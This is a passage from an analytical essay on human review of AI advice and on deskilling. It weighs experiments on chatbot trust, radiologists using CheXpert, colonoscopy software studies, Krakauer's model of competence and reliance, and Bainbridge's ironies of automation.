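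The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much thinking people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants counted as following it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole 14-point drop came from the half who consulted it, and their loss was still large, at about 27 points.

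In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. The limit lowered accuracy by roughly 11 to 14 points, whether people worked alone, had right advice or had wrong advice. Hurried participants followed the chatbot's right answers less often than the control group, 67.4 per cent of the time against 80.3, but followed its wrong answers almost as often, 72.3 per cent against 74.6. The larger drop for right answers could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that hurry made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they accepted it 73.2 per cent of the time, corrected it 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1 per cent. Under the time limit, they corrected it only 6.2 per cent of the time and rejected it without finding the right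 answer 13.8 per cent. Some of these failures were people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. A hurried radiologist may likewise doubt a proposal but have no time to work out a better one.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance of winning $20, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and also followed its right answers slightly more often. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, despite repeatedly seeing that the chatbot made mistakes. Radiologists rarely learn within seconds whether a report was right, so they would probably improve less.

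Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the puzzles show the effect cleanly but do not show how people use AI in ordinary life. Participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot, since ordinary chatbots seldom miss such puzzles and this one had secret instructions to fail. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice also made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

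### What a reviewer adds

A short calculation shows whether a person who reviews a system's advice makes the final answers more accurate. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right. Let A be the rate at which the person accepts right advice, and B the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Somebody who rejects advice must find an answer alone. Let h1 be how often that answer is right when the AI was right, and h0 how often it is right when the AI was wrong. (A person can reject right advice and still end up right, for example by working through the case and coming back to the same diagnosis.) The accuracy of the person and the AI together is

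*q*[A + (1 − A)h1] + (1 − *q*)(1 − B)h0.

Suppose *q* = 0.90, A = 0.85, B = 0.60, h1 = 0.5 and h0 = 0.7. In 2,000 scans, the AI gets 1,800 right. The reviewer rejects 270 of those and replaces half of them, 135, with wrong answers. The AI gets the other 200 wrong. The reviewer rejects 80 of those and finds the right answer for 56. The pair gets 1,721 scans right, or 86.05 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the AI alone, even though the reviewer caught 40 per cent of the AI's errors.

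The person adds accuracy only when they correct more errors than they introduce:

(1 − *q*)(1 − B)h0 > *q*(1 − A)(1 − h1).

This is the same as requiring *q* to be below a threshold:

*q* < (1 − B)h0 / [(1 − B)h0 + (1 − A)(1 − h1)].

In the example the threshold is 0.28/0.355, or about 0.79. This reviewer would improve the results of an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time but worsens those of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation with the acceptance rates from Shaw and Nave's experiments. For simplicity, those three rows assume that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and that anyone who rejects a right answer ends up wrong.

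| Reviewer | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Adds accuracy if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 85% | 60% | 79% of the time |
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 73% |
| Third experiment, control group | 87.6% | 80.0% | 62% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 84% |

If a person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, they are no better than chance at choosing when to trust the AI. The pair's accuracy is then a weighted average of the AI's and the person's own, so it can exceed the AI's only if the person is more accurate than the AI. If the person accepts all the advice, the pair's accuracy equals the AI's, *q*.

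The acceptance rates may change when a company installs a better AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI examined CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the formula, B rises with *q*, which cancels some of the gain from the better system.

The formula also weights all errors equally. The reviewer in the example corrected 56 errors and introduced 135, so the review is worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than about 2.4 times as bad as the introduced ones. A radiologist who catches missed cancers but also orders some needless follow-up scans could easily meet that condition.

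### Radiologists with CheXpert

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI system called CheXpert, both, or neither. CheXpert gave a probability for each disease but used only the X-ray. The study judged diagnoses against the assessments of five specialists in chest radiology. These specialists could be wrong about a patient, but many chest diseases have no definitive test.

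CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to CheXpert's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it by about 4 per cent. CheXpert's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of disease was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range, and these gains and losses offset each other in the average.

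The researchers attribute this to two errors in how radiologists combined the evidence. Radiologists gave CheXpert's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow leads the radiologist to put the probability at 40 per cent. If CheXpert also reports 40 per cent because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 40. A radiologist who treated the prediction as fully independent evidence would go up to 80 per cent, and one who made the same mistake but gave the prediction a quarter of its weight would reach about 51 per cent. So a radiologist can give the software too little weight and still write a less accurate report because of it.

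A statistical model that combined both sources well would have beaten 86 per cent of the radiologists, so combining them offered some gain, though not a large one. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists actually used the predictions, it is best for most patients to leave the diagnosis to either the radiologist or the AI alone. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer system that also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less to add.

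### Combinations in other fields

The radiology result fits an earlier pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

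One of their examples compares two tasks from the same laboratory, with the same interface and equally accurate AI. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73 per cent, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. For identifying birds, the AI alone scored 73 per cent, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Because the combined score for birds was higher than either score alone, these people must have known fairly well when to trust themselves over the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

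These experiments varied greatly, and most predate widespread use of language models. About 85 per cent of the effects concerned choosing from a fixed set of options. On the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, people and AI together seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but this could be due to chance. Later medical evidence is similar to the earlier results on decisions. In a 2024 trial reported by Margondai and colleagues, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. As AI systems improve, they will be stronger than people on more tasks, and on such tasks a person making the final choice has tended to lower accuracy.

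A 2025 study in *PNAS* had a more hopeful result: across 2,133 medical cases, mixed groups of doctors and AI models diagnosed more accurately than either did alone. The researchers pooled diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, though Autor and Manyika present the study as a trial in which doctors reviewed the models' suggestions. Keeping the diagnoses separate probably explains much of the success. The doctors and the models tended to make different mistakes, and no doctor could anchor on a model's answer because none had seen one before giving their own. A rule also combined the opinions, so no doctor had to decide how much weight to give a model. The study is good evidence that doctors know things the models miss, but it doesn't show much about how doctors behave once the advice is on their screen.

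### Do bad automation tools make bad collaborators?

Autor and Manyika blame the CheXpert result on the tool's design. They argue that a machine designed to automate a whole task but unable to do so also makes a bad collaboration tool, because it interferes with the user's expertise. CheXpert's designers built it to read scans as a radiologist does, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could not discuss the case with it and had to choose between its estimate and their own.

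The radiologists in the experiment double-counted information from CheXpert, which mostly repeated work they were already doing on the same image. Information they lacked, such as a tool's summary of 300 pages of medical history, would be much harder to count twice.

But CheXpert read X-rays better than most of the professionals, so it was not a bad automation tool. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI was better than the people, the reverse of what the claim implies. Part of that reversal comes from the measure they used, because a strong AI is harder to beat. Compared with working alone, people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were. Autor and Manyika also say that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but on average it did not change. The models in the *PNAS* study could produce complete diagnoses on their own and still combined well with doctors.

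A lack of information about the tool does not fully explain the result either. The radiologists saw CheXpert's probabilities, figures on its past accuracy and fifty worked examples before they began, although Autor and Manyika say that it offered little transparency and so left them no way to tell when to trust it. In the pooled experiments, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a reliable difference. A system that gives a finished verdict seems to be a poor adviser for anyone who cannot tell when the verdict is wrong, however good the system is. Dividing the work might avoid the problem, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

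### Rubber-stamping

A person who approves a system's output without examining it is *rubber-stamping*. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is a poor test for this, though managers often use it. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 90 per cent of its proposals. A reviewer with the acceptance rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment accepts 91.4 per cent, even though they let four out of five errors through. Regulators enforcing laws that require meaningful human review face the same difficulty.

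Counting overrides can also make a harmful reviewer look independent. The reviewer in the worked example overrules the AI in 17.5 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as the perfect reviewer, and the resulting decisions are about four points less accurate than the AI's own. How often a reviewer accepts good advice and how often they accept bad advice have to be measured separately, which requires knowing the right answer in some cases. A hospital can plant wrong proposals to measure how often its radiologists accept bad advice, but it also needs to know how often they reject good advice.

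## What happens to the user's skill

The calculations about reviewers treated a radiologist's skill as fixed, but it may change over years of reading scans alongside software. *Competence* is how well a person performs without the system. It is hard to judge from everyday results, because a skilled doctor and an unskilled one can send out equally good reports as long as the software works.

*Deskilling*, strictly, means losing a skill through lack of practice, though people use the word loosely for several kinds of loss. It could happen to a radiologist who read scans alone for ten years and then spent another ten approving software's proposals. *Never-skilling* means not acquiring a skill because a system did the tasks that would have taught it. It could happen to a trainee who joined the same hospital after the software arrived. The two doctors might do equally badly without the software,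 but the older one may recover faster. Psychologists distinguish how well a person has stored something from how easily they can retrieve it, and disuse mostly affects retrieval.

Some skills disappear without harming anyone. Few drivers today could start a car with a crank handle, which doesn't matter because their cars don't have one. The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that the worry about deskilling is really about losing a capacity people still need. That is a sensible limit, but it is easy to misjudge what people still need. A working tool can make a skill look unnecessary until the tool fails or a learner needs that skill to acquire another.

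Never-skilling can also happen to experienced people. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people who have already developed their ability in a field from those still developing it, and points out that one person can be in both positions. A programmer with fifteen years' experience is a beginner again when learning an unfamiliar code library.

### A model of competence and reliance

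Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models mathematically how skill and habit change together. He calls a tool complementary if its users keep their competence after they give it up, and competitive if using it makes them more dependent and less able without it. His model follows one user with two quantities, both between 0 and 1. They are competence, ι (iota), and reliance, x, which is the probability that the user hands any given step of a task to the tool.

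dι/dt = r(1 − x)(ι_max − ι) − μxι

dx/dt = βaσ(ι_c − ι)(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

The left-hand sides are the rates at which competence and reliance change over time. In the first equation, the user does a share 1 − x of the steps and learns from them, but learns less as competence nears its ceiling. Steps handed to the tool reduce competence. In the second equation, reliance rises when the tool is available and competence is low, and falls when the tool is hard to get.

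| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | how fast practice builds competence | 1.0 |
| μ | how fast handing over steps erodes it | 1.2 |
| ι_max | the ceiling on competence | 1.0 |
| a | availability of the tool, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| β | how strongly an available tool draws the user in | 3.0 |
| ι_c | the competence below which handing over becomes tempting | 0.5 |
| σ | a switch that runs from 0 (no temptation) to 1 (full temptation) | depends on ι |
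| k | how sharply that switch turns | 12 |
| α | how fast users drop a tool that is unavailable | 1.0 |
| ε | how fast they drop it for other reasons | 0.1 |

The switch is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−kz)). Its value is 0.08 at a competence of 0.7, so the user feels little temptation, and 0.92 at a competence of 0.3.

In a steady state neither quantity changes, so both right-hand sides equal zero. With the tool available at a = 0.6, the two equations simplify to

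ι = (1 − x)/(1 + 0.2x) and x = 1.8σ/(1.8σ + 0.5).

A competence of 0.19 is one of three steady states. It puts the switch at 0.98, which gives a reliance of 0.78, and a user who hands over 78 per cent of the steps has a long-run competence of 0.19.

| State at a = 0.6 | Competence | Temptation (σ) | Reliance | Gained by practice | Lost by handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
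| Unstable | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Dependent | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Users don't stay in the middle state for long. If competence slips from 0.67 to 0.60, reliance rises to 0.45, which pulls competence down towards 0.50 and raises reliance again. If competence instead rises to 0.75, reliance falls to 0.15 and competence climbs towards 0.83. Two people with the same tool and the same access can therefore end up with competences of 0.99 and 0.19 because one of them learned the task first.

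The number of steady states depends on availability. Below about 0.38, only the competent state exists, and everyone eventually reaches it. Above about 0.87, only the dependent state exists, and everyone reaches it, however well they once knew the task. In between, both states exist, and the user's history determines which one they reach.

If a skilled user's employer raises availability from 0.6 to 0.9, competence falls to about 0.06. If the employer then goes back to 0.6, competence recovers only to 0.19, because the user is now on the wrong side of the watershed. Availability would have to fall below 0.38 before the old skill returned. This lag, in which reversing the cause does not reverse the effect, is called *hysteresis*. Krakauer therefore recommends teaching arithmetic before handing out calculators, and programming before coding agents.

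The model fits experts less well than he suggests. He claims that it predicts the adult who learned arithmetic at school, does nearly every sum on a calculator and can still add. But long-run competence in the first equation depends only on how much the user hands over, so anyone who handed over 78 per cent of their sums would end with a competence of 0.19, whatever they had learned as a child. A user in the competent state always hands over fewer than one step in ten. People in the model use the tool only because they are weak at the task, whereas an accountant uses a calculator because it is quicker.

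### Maps and satellite navigation

The ceiling ι_max depends on the tool. Krakauer calls it *transparency*, the fraction of the tool's workings that a user can rebuild in their own mind. A map shows how the streets connect, and someone who has used one for a month can often picture the town without it. Satellite navigation gives the driver instructions but hides the calculation that turns a position into a route. Krakauer estimates the transparency of a map at 0.93 and that of satellite navigation at 0.25, but these figures are not measurements.

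With a ceiling of 0.25, a user can never get above 0.5, the level at which handing over becomes tempting. At an availability of 0.6, competence settles at about 0.05. In the model, this happens to everyone, including a taxi driver with twenty years' knowledge of the city.

That result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Krakauer does not let anyone start above the tool's ceiling, so the taxi driver begins at 0.25. Even without that rule, the practice term in the first equation turns negative when competence exceeds the ceiling, so a driver above it would get worse by navigating without the device. The model treats all practice as practice with the tool, but drivers also learn from street signs, passengers and getting lost.

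The evidence on navigation is better than the model's account of it. Krakauer cites a study that followed habitual users of satellite navigation for three years and found that their spatial memory declined in proportion to their use. The heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it less likely that bad navigators used the device more. In another study, people who followed a navigation device learned less about their route than people who used a map or walked it unaided. Map readers still have to match the map to the street and choose where to turn, so it is hard to tell whether they learn more because the map is transparent or because it leaves them more to do.

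### When the tool holds the goal

Krakauer also considers a case in which the user loses more than a skill. He defines the agent in any pair of person and tool as whichever holds the policy, meaning the choice of the goal and the next step. Usually this is the person. In his model, the policy passes to the tool when the goal is uncertain and the tool is better than the person at working out what to aim for, and at least as good at remembering and carrying out steps, because the pair then reaches a result sooner. A manager who asks an AI system for last year's sales by region still holds the goal. One who asks it what the company should do next, and then carries out the plan, has become what Krakauer calls an "agentic-instrument".

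He argues that this is nearly impossible to undo, because the person would have to learn the tool's whole model of the problem. His formula multiplies the ceiling on what the person can learn by 1/(1 + m/B), where m is the amount they would have to learn and B is their capacity to learn, which he sets at 1,000 units. He sets m at 500 million for a language model whose output the user accepts uncritically, which lowers the ceiling almost to zero. He sets m at 200 for one whose output the user reconstructs and checks, which lowers the ceiling only from 0.90 to 0.75.

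The first half of the argument is sound as a warning, since people do ask AI systems what they ought to want. But in the model, the goal goes to whichever side reaches it sooner, and speed is a sensible criterion only once someone has decided what counts as reaching the goal. The claim that the change is permanent is weaker. A company can dismiss a consultant without learning everything the consultant knows. In the same way, the manager can reject the plan and choose a different aim, though choosing a good one without help may be much harder.

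### How much of the model has evidence behind it

The evidence for the parts of the model varies a good deal in strength, and it is strongest for the decay of unused skills. Krakauer cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people lost about 1.4 standard deviations of performance after a year without practice. Fitting a curve to its results, he estimates that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. There is also experimental evidence that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, and that handing over one task makes them more likely to hand over the next.

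Airline pilots are Krakauer's main example of a skill that fades at work. In one study, how well pilots flew by hand was much more closely related to how recently they had practised than to their total experience or the time since their training. Other research describes pilots who rarely fly by hand losing confidence, leaving more to the autopilot and so getting even less practice. This resembles the rise of reliance in the second equation. Krakauer grades the evidence for his practice term as strong and based on randomised trials, but the participants in those trials were children learning the abacus. The study of pilots found a correlation, and pilots who fly better may also choose to fly by hand more often.

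The thresholds have much weaker support. The figures of 0.38 and 0.87 depend on the values Krakauer chose in the table of symbols. In his extension of the model, a skill that is harder to acquire has a lower upper threshold, and beyond a certain difficulty there is no hysteresis. Nobody has observed the hysteresis directly. Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect, since it comes from the pilots' vicious circle, and says that no study has measured competence, reliance and availability together. To test for hysteresis, researchers would have to make a tool more available to a group of people, then less available, and see whether their skill came back at the same level of availability at which it had disappeared.

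### Colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software draws boxes around suspicious patches on the live video, much like arrangement B for the scan.

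Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without such software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the 19 doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so any loss of skill would be deskilling in the strict sense.

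The drop may not reflect a loss of skill. The study did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without software, and Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or some other trend could have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Sánchez classes the finding as an early signal.

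Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

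| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in their rate from the first phase, after adjusting for differences between the patients. The unadjusted rate suggested a partial gain, but the patients in the last phase were older and more of them had symptoms. The software made no significant difference to the experienced doctors at any stage. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

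The Norwegian trial had only thirteen doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It was still large enough for a rough comparison with the Polish study, in which the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 per cent. The Norwegian confidence intervals are consistent with a fall of up to 24 per cent for experienced doctors and 21 per cent for inexperienced ones, so a loss as big as the Polish one is unlikely there, though a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough partly because the two studies counted different growths.

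Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who expects a box to appear may look less carefully on days when none will, and may start looking carefully again once the software is gone. In an earlier laboratory study, doctors' eyes moved less far across the screen when the software was on. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the software and so lost little skill by using it. It did not improve their results, and some users disliked its alert sound.

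Krakauer's model is compatible with both results. It predicts that competence returns when a tool disappears, as it did in Norway. Neither study tested the model's disputed prediction that skill stays low when a tool merely becomes less available.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Learners are more exposed than established professionals because they have less competence to fall back on. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half had an assistant in a sidebar, GPT-5, which had been given the correct answer to each problem. After 11 or 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment did the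 same with reading comprehension. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

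The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could pass that test without being able to do fractions. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

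In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people who had the assistant how they had used it. The 61 per cent who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so the results appear to show clearly that getting answers does harm and getting hints does not.

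But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The remaining 12 per cent, only 37 people, did not use it and solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had worked alone, so this lead must come from differences between the people or from chance. The answer-seekers fell short of the control group by the same 12 points. Differences between people that the pretest missed could therefore account for much of the contrast between answers and hints.

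The experiments are also short, and adults do not lose the ability to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. More likely, people who had the assistant missed the practice that warmed up everyone else, or working alone felt like more trouble after instant answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they could not say whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months.

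Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change people's use of AI by deducting points for it. In the study, 124 adults worked on logic puzzles in which they arranged six objects to satisfy five rules, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points from the one point a solved puzzle earned. People with the smaller deduction asked for help about twice as often as those with the larger one. All three groups got faster with practice, but the group without AI improved most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with the larger deduction and 1.32 for the group with the smaller one.

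These differences between the groups are weak evidence. They passed only a lenient statistical test, and the people with cheap help were slower at the end but just as accurate. The share of time people spent working alone before asking for help may be more informative, because it predicted how much they improved and the number of requests did not. Of two otherwise average people, the one who worked alone for an extra minute out of the 20 would be about 1.5 per cent more accurate and 2.5 per cent quicker at the end. Nobody assigned people to work alone for longer, so keener people may have both waited longer and improved more. But the result agrees with Krakauer's first equation, in which the damage depends on how many steps a person hands over, not on how often they consult the tool.

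### Learning to code with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment closer to training at work. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to fix them themselves.

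The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. When Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings, they found that participants used the assistant in six ways.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
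| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

With groups this small, one or two unusual people could have produced any of these scores, and again people chose their own approach. The table still suggests that using AI carefully mostly protected learning without improving it, since only the last group, of two people, clearly beat the programmers who had no AI. The slowest group also learned least. Its members asked the assistant 5 to 15 questions each, mostly to get errors fixed.

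Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so their commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result. The trial used a chatbot running GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people no longer need to write detailed questions. Krakauer cites Anthropic's account of the trial by title but describes it as an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, which makes the support for his model look much larger than it is.

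The experiments on learners lasted between about 15 minutes and an hour per person. Records of practice over years are harder to interpret, because nobody knows exactly who used AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt with fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users whose practice showed more of these signs improved more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain in rating. Choosing easier problems could produce the same pattern, since it would also slow improvement.

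Users who had reached the main international contests, which ban AI in both the contests and their qualifying rounds, showed no clear slowdown. Among those who took up programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, teams whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern scored slightly higher. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to practise more and kept out those who had used it to practise less.

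### When skill survives or grows

Studies have found both gains and losses in users' skill. Fan describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that the effects range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that no study supports a claim about the whole population in either direction.

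Yao describes two gains outside schools. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced, so they had evidently learned from it. Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent but leaves the player to find the moves, and tournaments forbid its use. Tutoring systems that give hints can likewise avoid much of the harm done by systems that give answers.

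The same tool can also affect colleagues differently. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, AI improved the drafts they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a control group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. An employer who looked only at the assisted drafts would miss these differences, because every group's drafts improved.

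### Is losing some skills the price of gaining others?

In "The Age of De-Skilling", an October 2025 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls the worry about lost skills "far from fanciful", but replies that people have always given up some skills to gain others. In a passage reprinted in a blog post of the same title (Bownds, 2025), he argues that capability belongs to networks of people as well as to individuals. No one person knows how to make a pencil, for instance, because it takes foresters, millers, miners and chemists, but nobody minds because each of them can rely on the others.

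Losing a skill is not always harmful. A family doctor who cannot read a CT scan loses nothing by sending it to a radiologist, and has more time to learn what family doctors need to know.

The reply holds only if somebody in the network still has the skill. People who cannot make a pencil rely on a forester who can judge timber. If every hospital sends its scans to the same software, the family doctor and the radiologist may both come to rely on a skill that no person has. Krakauer extends his model to whole populations to describe how this could happen. In the model, a tool becomes more reliable as more people use it, so people benefit from keeping the skill when few use the tool and from dropping it when everybody does. Either habit then sustains itself, and a society can remain dependent on the tool even if it would be better off with the skill widespread. His figures are only illustrative.

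Some skills are also steps towards others. An adult may safely forget how to multiply fractions, but a child who never learns will struggle with algebra and won't know what they have missed. Appiah's bargain works best for people who already have a skill and can choose whether to keep it. It works less well when some people gain and others lose. If a law firm's senior partners produce better drafts while some of its juniors never learn to write one, the firm may be satisfied with the results for years.

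Other skills cannot pass to anyone else in the network. In the biopsy decision, only the patient can say how much a collapsed lung would matter to her, and forming that view takes some practice at thinking about hard choices. The experiments measured skill with fractions, polyps and code, so they give no direct evidence on whether people lose that ability when a system weighs the options for them.

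## Why the overseer needs the skill

*Oversight* means watching a system's work with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this is often harder than doing the work, and that automation takes away the practice an overseer needs. If she is right, a hospital should not accept that its radiologists will lose some skill just because software now reads the scans and they only oversee it.

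### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mostly about industrial plants, where a computer keeps a process steady and an operator deals with whatever goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them but, as Licklider had also noticed, leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator usually ends up with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

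An overseer needs practised skill to take over from an automatic system. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and leave it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may now control it like an inexperienced operator. When the process swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy.

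The operator also has to work out what is wrong. That takes knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing what happens. It also takes a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do that. And because the machine usually hands over control when something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice.

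Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well.

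Bainbridge expected the problem to grow with time. The people who watched the first automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

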